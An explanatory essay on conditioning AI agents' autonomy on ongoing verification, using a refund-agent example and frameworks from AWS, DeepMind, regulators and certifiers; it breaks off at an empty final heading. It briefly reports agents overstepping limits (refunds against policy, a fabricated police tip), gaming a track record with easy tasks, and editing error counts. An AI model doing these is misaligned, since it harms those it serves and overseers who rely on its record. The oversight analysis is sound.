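# Conditioning AI agent autonomy on ongoing verification rather than one-time approval

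## Two ways to permit an AI agent to act

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions as well as produce text. For example, it might search a database, send emails or move money. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which actions it may take without asking first. Under *one-time approval*, someone tests and approves the agent before deployment, and the approval stands until someone reopens the decision. Under *ongoing verification*, someone keeps measuring the agent's work while it is in use, and the agent keeps its permissions only while the results are good enough.

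Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent, in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), trace the disagreement to the 1970s and find it among today's leading developers too. OpenAI's definition covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's depends on whether a language model directs its own process and its use of tools, the software functions it can call. A broad definition is enough for discussing permissions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model, operates in an environment and takes actions within it. The agent works in a loop, which the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. For example, an agent that handles refunds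 reads the customer's message and the order record, calls the payment system, reads the confirmation, and then repeats the loop.

*Autonomy* is how far an agent may act without a person approving or checking the action first. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a great deal if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. Developers can therefore raise or lower an agent's autonomy from month to month without changing its model or tools, and ongoing verification depends on this.

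### A refund agent under each regime

Agents that pay refunds already exist. The Amazon Web Services product notice *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) gives the example of a call-centre agent that looks up an order, processes the refund and updates the customer's record with no human involved.

Suppose an online shop uses such an agent for 1,000 refunds a week, 700 of them for $50 or less and 300 for between $50 and $500. The shop could let the agent work at any of three levels. At the lowest, the agent drafts each refund and a clerk approves it. At the next, it issues refunds of up to $50 by itself and drafts the rest for approval. At the highest, it issues refunds of up to $500 by itself. Moving the agent up a level is a *promotion*, and moving it down is a *demotion*. *Revocation* takes a permission away completely. The shop may also set a *ceiling*,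 which is the most autonomy the agent can have for an action, however well it performs. For example, the shop might require a clerk to approve every refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase.

Under one-time approval, the shop runs the agent on a few hundred old cases, likes the results, and gives it the $500 permission on the first Monday. By the end of the month, the agent has paid about 4,000 refunds without a clerk. Under ongoing verification, the agent spends its first two weeks drafting while the shop counts how often clerks overturn its drafts. Clerks seldom do, so in the third week the shop lets the agent pay small refunds. By the end of the month, it has paid 1,400 refunds by itself, and larger ones still need a clerk. After the first month, one-time approval looks better because the agent has made few mistakes either way and one-time approval has cost the shop far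 less in clerks' wages.

Suppose that some months later, when the agent holds the $500 permission under both regimes, the shop changes its returns policy and the agent starts to refund items sent back too late. One refund in twenty is now wrong, or 50 a week. Under one-time approval, nobody is assigned to check. Perhaps someone finds the fault in the quarterly accounts after ten weeks, when the shop has paid 500 refunds it did not owe. Under ongoing verification, a reviewer rechecks 100 refunds a week, a *sampling rate* of 10%, and two wrong refunds in a week's sample send the agent back to drafting. With a fault this large, there is about a 97% chance that the first week's sample will trigger that rule. If it does, the shop makes roughly 50 wrong refunds instead of 500, and the clerks go back to approving every refund until someone fixes the agent.

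A smaller fault takes much longer to catch. If only five refunds a week are wrong, the chance that two or more of them appear in the sample is about one in twelve, so the fault will run for twelve weeks on average before the rule catches it, longer than with the quarterly accounts. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong refund. Real reviewers and automatic monitors miss some (the share they miss is their *miss rate*), and each miss adds to the delay.

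Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, relays an example of this kind of fault from Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. In the same article, Noe Ramos, vice president of AI operations at the software company Agiloft, warns that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale, with small errors adding up over time.

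A regime is conditional only if the agent's permission depends on the results of checks made after deployment. Checking alone is not enough, since many companies that approve an agent once also keep logs and read complaints. If the shop's reviewer writes a weekly report but the agent's $500 limit stays the same whatever the report contains, the shop is still using one-time approval.

### The five parts of a conditional regime

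Any regime that makes an agent's autonomy depend on its conduct needs five parts: a *permission* to perform one kind of action within stated limits; a measurement of how the agent uses that permission; a rule for promotion and demotion; a *grantor*, the person or body that gives and withdraws permissions; and a mechanism that puts a withdrawal into effect. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes such a regime in enough detail to compare it with the shop's.

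| Part | The shop's refund agent | AWS's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Issue refunds up to $50, later up to $500 | Four tiers, from reading and listing only to full access with audit afterwards |
| Measurement | Clerks' corrections to drafts; later, a recheck of 100 refunds a week | A score from 0 to 100 over the last 50 actions, combining accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency |
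| Promotion and demotion | Up after two weeks of drafts that clerks seldom overturn; down after two wrong refunds in a week's sample | Up when the score stays above a threshold for all 50 actions; down at once when safety falls below its own floor |
| Grantor | The head of customer service | The operators who set the thresholds, which software then applies |
| Enforcement | The payment system refuses any refund above the agent's current limit | A gateway outside the agent checks every tool call against the current tier |

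AWS offers its numbers as a starting template, and anyone using them for refunds would first need to consider whether they fit. At 1,000 refunds a week, 50 actions is about a third of a day's work.

Enforcement is the easiest part to leave out of a written policy. If the refund agent holds a password to the payment system that works for any amount, it will keep paying $400 refunds even after the head of customer service demotes it in a memo. AWS runs some checks inside the agent's process but treats them only as a fast first filter. The gateway that applies the tier sits between the agent and its tools and denies any action that no policy expressly permits. The operators' software demotes an agent by restoring a prohibition at the gateway, which works whether or not the agent cooperates.

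The choice of who grants permission deserves more care than it usually gets. In the shop, the head of customer service is also responsible for the clerks' wages, which creates a constant incentive to promote the agent early and demote it late. Letting software decide, as AWS does, removes that incentive from individual decisions, but it returns when someone has to choose the thresholds.

### From usage control to AI delegation

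Computer security faced the same problem with human users long before AI agents. In the classic model of access control, an administrator records that a user may read a file, and the user can then read it repeatedly until someone explicitly revokes the right. The system checks the right when access begins but not afterwards. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposed a broader model, called usage control, in which the system can decide again during access, continuously or at intervals, and can cut access off partway through. The "ABC" in the name stands for the three things a decision can depend on: authorizations, which are rules about the attributes of the user and the resource; obligations, which are things the user must do before or during use; and conditions, which are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

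Park and Sandhu also allowed a user's attributes to change as a result of use. For example, a prepaid balance runs down as the customer uses a service, and access stops when it reaches zero. An agent's *track record*, the measured history of its actions on one kind of task, is a similar attribute. Each refund an agent issues changes its track record, which affects whether it may issue the next one. Park and Sandhu pointed out that a system using such attributes needs a trustworthy source for their values and a trustworthy way to change them. For example, a refund agent's track record would be worthless if the agent could edit its own error count.

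Park and Sandhu remarked that ongoing authorization was rarely implemented. Over the following years the idea spread through corporate security under the name "zero trust", and Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) described it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Zero Trust Architecture*. Under zero trust, an organisation never grants trust implicitly and evaluates it continually. The older practice resembled an airport, where everyone who has passed the one checkpoint is trusted at the gates beyond it. In a zero-trust network, access to one resource brings no automatic access to another, and a change in behaviour can trigger a fresh check in the middle of a session. A component called the policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, and a separate enforcement point opens or closes the connection.

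Zero trust provides only part of what a conditional regime needs, because most of its checks concern who is asking and whether their device is secure. The policy may also consider unusual behaviour, but a refund agent with valid credentials, running on a fully updated server and making its usual number of payments, could pass every check while refunding goods that were returned too late. Someone also has to measure whether the agent's work is correct.

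*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes a framework for handing tasks to AI agents in which an agent keeps its access rights only while it maintains the required measures of trust. If its reputation score drops suddenly, or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, an automatic circuit breaker cancels its credentials and any it has passed on to other agents. Authority also grows gradually, from capped transaction values and mandatory oversight for agents with little trust to minimal intervention for those with a strong reputation.

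Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, they want access to last no longer than the task and, where appropriate, to require human approval first. They also distinguish reputation, which is the agent's public record, from trust, which is the private threshold a particular delegator sets for a particular job. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still fall short of the threshold for a dangerous job. They recognize that an agent could game its record by taking only simple, low-risk tasks, earning a high score that is no evidence of how it handles hard ones.

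### Two claims for ongoing verification

People who favour ongoing verification usually claim both that it catches failures that one-time approval missed and that it lets useful autonomy grow sooner. These claims rest on different assumptions, and either could be true without the other.

One-time approval can miss later failures because it is based only on what the tester saw. AWS gives the example of an agent that is accurate on Monday but goes wrong on Tuesday, after someone has changed its instructions or updated its model. Digital Today describes a beverage maker whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of excess units. A test carried out before those labels existed could not have included them. Ongoing verification does better only if it detects the fault and permission is withdrawn before most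 of the harm occurs. It suits refunds well, since each error is small and the errors occur one after another. But an agent that can delete a customer database may cause serious harm with a single error, and a check the following week would be too late. That is why Tomašev and colleagues want failures in irreversible, high-stakes tasks to stop the work at once or go to a human.

Whether ongoing verification makes an agent's autonomy grow faster depends on what the grantor would otherwise have done. If the grantor would have approved the agent on the first day, verification slows that growth, as it did in the refund agent's first month. It speeds growth up only if the grantor would have refused or kept the agent in testing for half a year. That situation is common according to AWS, which says most teams choose between full access, which is risky, and read-only access, which wastes most of what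 the agent could do. A team limited to read-only access could gain from granting a small permission that it can take back. But the gain lasts only if good conduct at one level predicts good conduct at the next, and a thousand correct $20 refunds may be weak evidence of how the agent will treat a customer who is lying about a $450 refund.

Left to themselves, people give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent. Experienced users moved towards letting the agent proceed without approving each step, and the longest sessions passed forty minutes. The same users interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. This is an informal version of conditional autonomy, in which each user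 decides how much freedom to grant based on their own impressions of the agent. It shows that people want to work this way, but their growing comfort doesn't establish whether the agent had earned the extra freedom.

A shop could catch failures without expanding the agent's autonomy gradually, or the reverse. If it gave the agent the $500 permission on the first day, watched it closely and stood ready to withdraw the permission, it would catch failures without any gradual growth in autonomy. If it promoted the agent on a fixed monthly schedule and never demoted it, autonomy would grow but failures would go through. Pursuing both creates a problem, because promotion saves money mainly by removing checks. A clerk sees all 1,000 refunds a week at the drafting level, but a reviewer sees only 100 at the $500 level, so the shop has the least evidence about its agent when the agent can do the most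 damage.

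## What one-time approval can and cannot establish

A grantor who approves an agent only once has to learn everything that matters about it beforehand. This is a severe limit, but testing before deployment can also do things that later checks cannot, and most product law still starts with such testing.

### The case for approving once

Testers can try things that nobody should try on customers. Before the shop's refund agent handles a live case, they can send it forged receipts, threaten it, or hide instructions in a photograph of a damaged parcel, and nobody loses money if the agent pays. Testers can also concentrate on rare cases. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 comes with a forged receipt, or one a week at the shop's volume. A reviewer who rechecks 10% of refunds will see one about every ten weeks, while a tester can write 200 in a few days. A few days of testing can therefore provide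 more evidence than years of sampling about dangers that someone has already thought of.

Advance testing matters most for failures that nobody can undo, such as an agent emailing the shop's customer records to a stranger, because later checks can only prevent a repeat. A clerk who approves each email could stop the first leak, but then the agent has no autonomy for that action. When an agent is allowed to do something irreversible by itself, whoever grants that permission has to rely on technical limits set in advance and on testing, which can prevent only the failures it reveals.

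A single approval also makes it clear who decided. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents, replied to a Financial Stability Board consultation in July 2026. Its reply, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends a written conclusion for high-risk uses that identifies the system, its operating limits, the evidence, the remaining risks and the person accountable. If the agent later fails, everyone knows whose judgment to examine. Under ongoing verification, responsibility can spread across the person who set the thresholds, the reviewer who checked the samples and the engineer who wrote the demotion software. AIUC also wants such records for decisions to continue using a system, so a conditional regime can have them, but someone must keep writing them.

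Developers also want to know what their agents will be allowed to do. Under the shop's demotion rule, an agent with a constant error rate of five refunds in 1,000, which may be lower than the clerks' rate, will be sent back to drafting by chance about once every twelve weeks. Each time, the shop needs enough clerks to approve 1,000 refunds a week until it restores the agent's permission. A company selling the agent would therefore find it hard to promise customers a specific saving in wages.

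Finally, one-time approval is cheaper. If rechecking a refund takes six minutes, the shop's reviewer spends ten hours a week on the sample, or 520 hours a year, which costs $15,600 at $30 an hour. Testing the agent once on 300 old cases takes 30 hours. In the earlier example, weekly checks prevented about 450 wrong refunds, worth $22,500 if the average was $50. On those figures, the weekly checks save at least as much as they cost only if a fault of that size occurs at least once every seventeen months or so. A shop with a simple, stable returns policy might reasonably expect such faults to be rarer than that.

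### Why an approval loses its value

The argument against relying on one-time approval has four premises: tests cover only some of the situations an agent will meet, the agent changes, its surroundings change, and people use it in ways the testers did not. All four are true to some degree, but they support different remedies, and only some support continuous measurement.

Tests cover only some situations, and this is clearest for agents with open-ended tasks. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. The model came to a page about an unsolved killing, found the Philadelphia police's tip form and submitted a made-up sighting. A spam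 filter caught the tip before investigators saw it. The people who wrote the instructions had considered what might go wrong on a web page and made a sensible list, but it didn't mention false police tips.

Testing can also miss ordinary cases. If a situation arises in one refund out of 1,000, a test on 300 randomly chosen old cases has a 74% chance of containing no example of it, although the live agent will meet it about once a week. A grantor can reduce this problem by limiting the agent's actions, which are far easier to list than situations. Nobody can list everything a customer might say to the refund agent, but if the payment system accepts only refunds of up to $50, against a real order, to the card used for the purchase, a tester can check those limits thoroughly in a day. Incomplete testing is therefore a smaller worry for an agent with such limits than for one that can fill in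 any form on the internet.

An agent may change after approval. AIUC's list of changes that should prompt a reassessment includes new instructions, a newer model, new tools and data sources, different credentials and changes to the agent's memory. The operator makes most of these changes deliberately and can retest the agent each time. An agent with a fixed model, fixed instructions and no memory between cases doesn't drift by itself. The possibility of change is therefore mainly a reason to retest after changes, though it is harder to say whether the agent's old track record still counts. It is also a reason to measure continuously when changes come too often to test each one, or when a supplier alters the model without telling anyone.

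Changes in the surroundings are harder to control. The shop could retest the agent on the day it changes its returns policy, but it neither controls nor knows when fraudsters discover that the agent believes any customer who mentions a bereavement. A test run in spring is poor evidence about a trick invented that summer. The premise is strongest where people gain by fooling the agent and weakest for routine internal work, such as converting invoices from one format to another. Where it holds, retesting the agent only when the operator changes something isn't enough, and someone has to look at live results.

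The conditions an agent works in can differ from those it was tested in, even on the first day. A supplier may test a model in its own laboratory, while the shop connects that model to a payment system, gives it a returns policy and lets it read attachments. AIUC argues that an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot establish whether such a deployment has appropriate controls. A shop can remove much of this difference before approval by testing the complete agent, with its real tools and limits, on last month's refund requests. It can do little in advance about customers who change their behaviour because they know they are dealing with software.

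The four premises favor ongoing verification only if the people or software checking the agent will notice when it goes wrong. If the shop's reviewer learned the returns policy from the same outdated page as the agent, the reviewer will approve the same wrong refunds. Without competent checking, an approval still loses its value over time, and the weekly sample mostly makes that loss harder to see.

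### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Product regulators have long combined advance approval with duties that continue after sale. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows this pattern. It covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act's heaviest obligations concern two groups of high-risk systems. The first is listed in Annex III and includes AI that screens job applicants or scores creditworthiness. The second consists of products, or safety components of products, under the laws in Annex I, which cover goods such as lifts and medical devices. The shop's refund agent would probably fall into neither group.

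A provider must complete a *conformity assessment* before selling a high-risk system. This is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Providers do this check themselves for most Annex III systems. An independent body must do it for many Annex I products and some biometric systems, and its certificate lasts at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems.

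The Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. It defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count. This rule handles changes to the system reasonably well, but it does not cover changes in how people respond to the system. Suppose a system ranks job applicants, and applicants learn which phrases raise their scores. The rankings may become worthless, but no new assessment is due because the software and its purpose have not changed.

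*Post-market monitoring* is supposed to cover that gap. Providers must collect and analyse data about a high-risk system's performance throughout its life to judge whether it still complies. If it doesn't, they must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within fifteen days. This gives the Act the measurement that a conditional regime needs, and authorities can order a system off the market. But the Act has no general rule like the shop's rule about two wrong refunds, where a particular result removes the permission at once. The provider is usually the first to interpret the data, and it loses sales if it interprets them strictly.

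None of this binds new high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It attributes the unexpectedly heavy compliance burden partly to late technical standards and partly to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. It also provides a code for the bodies that will assess "emerging" technologies, and agentic AI is the only example it names.

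The amended Act also exempts systems put into use before the relevant date from its high-risk rules, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore start using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it made no significant changes to the design. The exemption gives the bank a reason to keep the software fixed, even though borrowers and the economy will keep changing.

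### Medical software at the FDA

Most medical software that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reaches the market through *clearance*, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new clearance. This works for a device that changes every few years, but it is awkward for software that could improve every month with new data.

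In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into the device statute, the *predetermined change control plan*. The company submits this plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might let the company retrain the software on images from a new make of scanner, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans kept out of training. Any change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules.

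The shop could copy this. Its head of customer service might decide once that any new model version can take over the agent's permissions if it handles at least 495 of 500 stored cases correctly. A version that scored lower would have to start again at drafting. She would then have approved both the agent and a rule for changing it. Such a plan removes much of the delay and cost of reapproval, but it doesn't protect against a new kind of fraud, because the company would have no reason to run the test when it hasn't changed anything.

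The FDA has also tried to move more of its scrutiny to the period after sale. In September 2017, it chose nine organisations for a pilot of software precertification, known as Pre-Cert. The agency ordinarily reviews devices product by product, as Silverman, its former head of device compliance, explains in *Digital Health Precertification*. Pre-Cert would have assessed the company as well. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes a process in which the FDA would appraise the company's organisational excellence, decide whether a given product needed review before sale, shorten any such review, and then use real-world performance data to verify that the product remained safe and effective.

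The pilot ended in September 2022 without becoming a permanent programme. The FDA concluded in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) that the approach was impractical under its existing legal powers. It thought fast-changing devices could benefit from a new regulatory approach, but that this would require legislation. Silverman thinks the idea deserves another attempt, with more support from Congress.

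Pre-Cert therefore provides little evidence about whether lighter review before sale and closer monitoring afterwards would make patients safer. It does show that a regulator can't simply replace review with monitoring. A grantor who gives up some scrutiny before deployment needs a firm right to see performance data later and the power to act on it. A shop can write both into its contract with the agent's supplier, but the FDA needed Congress to grant them.

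### Certificates that need repeated tests

A certificate with an expiry date falls between one-time approval and ongoing verification. AIUC-1, the standard behind AIUC's certificates for AI agents, also requires repeated tests while the certificate is valid. Under the 15 July 2026 release, which AIUC attached to its consultation reply, a company must have outside experts test its agent at least every three months for harmful and out-of-scope answers, made-up information, misuse of tools, and any other risks identified for that agent. Accredited auditors also reassess the company's controls each year. The certificate is valid for twelve months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents.

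AIUC uses refunds as one of its examples. To show that its agent can't make unauthorised refunds, a company would produce the agent's tool permission settings, transaction limits and records of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its role. These checks are much more specific to agents than an ordinary security audit, and they would show whether the shop's payment system blocks refunds above the agent's limit.

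Quarterly tests would be slower than the shop's weekly checks to catch the fault that made the agent refund goods returned too late. A fault that begins at a random point between quarterly tests runs for six and a half weeks on average before the next test, and for thirteen at most. At 50 wrong refunds a week, that means about 325 on average and up to 650, compared with roughly 50 under weekly checks. Even then, the tester will find the fault only if the test includes late returns and the tester knows the new policy.

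The quarterly test could find a rare fault sooner, though. Suppose ten customers a week return goods late and the agent wrongly refunds half of them, and it makes no other mistakes. The shop's weekly sample would take twelve weeks on average to trigger a demotion. A tester who thought to submit 50 late returns would see about 25 wrong payments, and would expose the fault after six and a half weeks on average. Like testing before deployment, repeated testing lets testers choose what to look for. The shop could get the same benefit by adding a few invented cases to the reviewer's sample each week.

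A certificate's value also depends on who decides what it covers. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor chooses which agent to submit, with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed. That gives them a reason to be strict only if the insurance losses would outweigh the income from certifying more agents.

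Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls under review. She runs Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. She was writing about frontier AI developers, but AIUC comes close to the situation she describes. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an assessment usually takes four to eight weeks and begins with AIUC's team finding gaps in the vendor's controls and working with the vendor to fix them. AIUC later tests the result.

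A buyer can avoid some of these problems by reading the test results. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model version, tools and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC itself cautions that a certificate does not show that a particular deployment is properly set up, and that reliance on a few certifiers could spread the same false confidence widely. It also leaves the deploying organisation to decide whether to use the agent. So a bad quarterly result reduces the refund agent's autonomy only if the shop has asked to see it and decided beforehand how to respond.

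The table compares the three approaches, using the shop's figures where they apply.

| | One-time approval | Renewable certificate | Ongoing verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Faults that testers provoke before deployment, including rare or irreversible ones they think to try | The same kinds of fault, if they exist on the day of a test, and weak controls at the annual audit | Faults in live work that a reviewer recognises, including some that nobody foresaw |
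| How fast | Before any customer meets the agent; later faults wait until someone reopens the decision | Up to 13 weeks after the fault begins, with quarterly tests | Usually within a week if 50 refunds a week are wrong; about 12 weeks on average if five are |
| At whose cost | The developer or the shop, once; about 30 hours to test 300 cases | The vendor, every quarter and every year, probably passed on in its prices | The shop, about 10 hours every week, plus the cost of errors made before detection |
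| What it misses | Situations outside the tests, and later changes in the agent, its surroundings or its use | Faults that come and go between tests, and anything outside the scope the vendor chose | The first irreversible failure, many rare faults, and errors that the reviewer also makes |

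## Choosing which permissions are granted separately

Before measuring an agent, a grantor has to decide how much each permission covers. The shop could set one level of autonomy for everything its refund agent does. It could set a level for each *skill*, meaning a job such as handling returns or answering questions about delivery. Or it could set a level for each kind of action, such as reading an order, paying a refund of up to $50 or emailing a customer. Narrow permissions are usually better, but they leave the shop with more records to keep and less data in each.

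### One level or many

An agent with a single level has a single error rate, which can hide a high error rate on one kind of task. Suppose the refund agent gets 7 of its 700 small refunds wrong each week and 15 of its 300 larger ones. Its overall error rate is 2.2%, which a shop that tolerates 3% would accept. But if small refunds average $20 and larger ones $120, the larger ones account for $1,800 of the $1,940 paid in error. With separate records, the shop would see that 5% of the larger refunds are wrong, and it could return all larger refunds to the clerks while the agent kept paying the small ones.

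Separate levels of autonomy also let an agent do more on its own. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), a design proposal for companies that run agents, sets trust separately for each skill. In its example, a sales agent on a single call judges by itself whether the caller is a promising customer but only drafts contract terms. With one level for the whole agent, the company would have to let it negotiate contracts unsupervised or have someone check every enquiry. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also sets autonomy skill by skill.

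A skill can still be too broad a unit for granting permission. Handling a return includes both reading the order, which changes nothing, and paying out money. Skills are a good unit for judging competence, because an agent that misunderstands the returns policy will get both small and large refunds wrong. Granting permission by kind of action, such as reading or paying, is better for limiting harm. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and restrict an agent to particular operations on particular data, such as reading certain rows of a database.

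Granting permissions separately takes longer because each one needs its own record of checked actions. Suppose the shop wants 300 rechecked refunds before it raises the agent's limit above $500. At 100 rechecked refunds a week, that takes three weeks. If the shop counts only the larger refunds, about 30 of each 100, it takes ten. If the agent also deletes five customer accounts a week, collecting 300 deletions would take 60 weeks even if someone checked every one. It therefore makes sense to separate two kinds of action only when their errors do very different amounts of harm or have different causes, which is not the case for $20 and $30 refunds.

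Limits can be much narrower than records, though. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for giving people permissions by role because nobody could issue new ones for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions as it assigns the task. When a customer asks about one order, the agent could receive permission to refund that order, once, up to the price paid. The shop would still count the result in its record for all refunds of that size. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. But the software must also apply the company's own policy, as the paper's design does, because a fraudster may have written the message that started the task.

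*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that such fine control was still uncommon in agent software in May 2026. It also warns that people can tire of permission requests and grant more than they should, as they do with phone apps. The shop can avoid much of this by setting its limits once in the payment system, so that clerks don't have to answer a prompt for each new permission.

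### Levels of autonomy

Many scales of autonomy grade an agent by what it can do. Lassiter and Bent describe one, adapted from the levels of driving automation, that runs from automating a single task to performing all tasks without oversight. Feng and colleagues instead define five levels by the user's role, where the user may be a person or another agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
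|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads; can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something that requires approval |
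| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, uses Level 2 as its minimum for inclusion. The scale fits refunds less well because Feng and colleagues grade how much of the work a person shares, while a grantor deciding about payments mainly needs to know whether someone checks before or after the money leaves. In its first two weeks, the shop's agent is already close to Level 4, since the clerk does little except approve, yet it can't pay a refund without that approval.

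Larsen and Moghaddam's four levels follow that distinction. At the *shadow* level, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At *assist*, a person approves each draft before the agent acts, as the shop's clerks do at the start. At *autonomous-sampled*, the agent acts and a person checks a sample, like the shop's reviewer. At *full*, the agent acts freely and someone audits the results later. The largest step is from assist to autonomous-sampled, because a mistake can then reach a customer before anyone sees it. Only a person may raise the level in this design, but software with fixed rules may lower it after a severe decline. Larsen and Moghaddam do not specify how results should otherwise change the level, and they have not yet tested the design against alternatives.

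The assist level protects the shop only if clerks read what they approve. Feng and colleagues worry that users who have lost interest will approve actions without looking. If a proper check takes six minutes, checking 1,000 refunds a week takes 100 hours of clerks' time. One full-time clerk would have less than two and a half minutes for each refund.

Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, instructions and tools in a given environment. The developer would give an outside body a working agent and an *autonomy case*, a documented argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would test the agent privately before issuing the certificate. Other developers and agents could then read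 the certificate before working with the agent.

One proposed way to find an agent's level is to run it on a set of tasks without help, then involve the user more in each round until the agent succeeds often enough. The level depends on the least help that suffices. This result is ambiguous, because an agent may need a person either to give an approval its developer required or to make up for its poor performance.

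A certificate would limit the autonomy of the shop's agent as a whole, so the shop could not use it to grant permission for refunds and account deletions separately. It is also closer to one-time approval than to ongoing verification. The developer would have to renew it after a change to the model, tools or environment, but the agent could pay hundreds of wrong refunds without losing it.

### Rating the risk of an action

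To set different levels for different actions, a grantor needs a way to compare their risks. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, propose this formula:

*R* = max(*C*, *I*, *S*)

Here *C* is confidentiality, or how sensitive the data are. *I* is irreversibility, or how hard it would be to restore the earlier state. *S* is scope, or how far the damage could spread. The risk *R* is the largest of the three. Shi and colleagues then divide a trust score *T* by *R*. *T* reflects how reliable the agent's information and tools are at that moment. If the ratio is high enough, the agent acts alone. If it is in the middle range, a person must confirm the action, and if it is low, the system blocks the action.

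The table applies this to the shop with invented risk scores between 0 and 1 and a trust score of 0.9. The agent acts alone at a ratio of 1.2 or more, which is the threshold in one of Shi and colleagues' cases. The system blocks anything below 1.0.

| Action | *C* | *I* | *S* | *R* | *T*/*R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 refund | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 | The agent pays |
| $2,000 refund | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | A clerk decides |
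| Deletion of an account | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | The system blocks it |

The two refunds involve the same kind of order record and affect one customer each, so they differ only in how much the shop would lose if the money never came back. Deleting an account destroys the customer's order history and store credit and may disrupt open orders. If the shop used the average of the three scores, the deletion would have a risk of 0.57 and a ratio of 1.6, and the agent could delete accounts by itself. Using the largest score instead prevents two mild ratings from offsetting a severe one.

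The shop can also make deletion easier to reverse, which could take a few days of engineering and justify more autonomy than a year of good conduct by the agent. If the shop kept deleted accounts for 30 days so that a clerk could restore them, irreversibility might fall to 0.3. The risk would then be 0.4 and the ratio 2.25, which is high enough for the agent to act alone.

Shi and colleagues deliberately leave likelihood out of the risk score, which is sensible for setting limits because a long clean record doesn't make a wrongful deletion less harmful. But rating actions one at a time doesn't account for volume. An agent that wrongly paid all 700 small refunds in a week would cost the shop $14,000, seven times as much as one bad $2,000 refund, so the shop also needs a cap on the weekly total. The decimals also warrant little confidence. If the shop had scored the $2,000 refund's irreversibility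 at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the agent could have paid it on its own. Ratings of low, medium and high are probably as precise as anyone can justify.

### Ceilings and expiry dates

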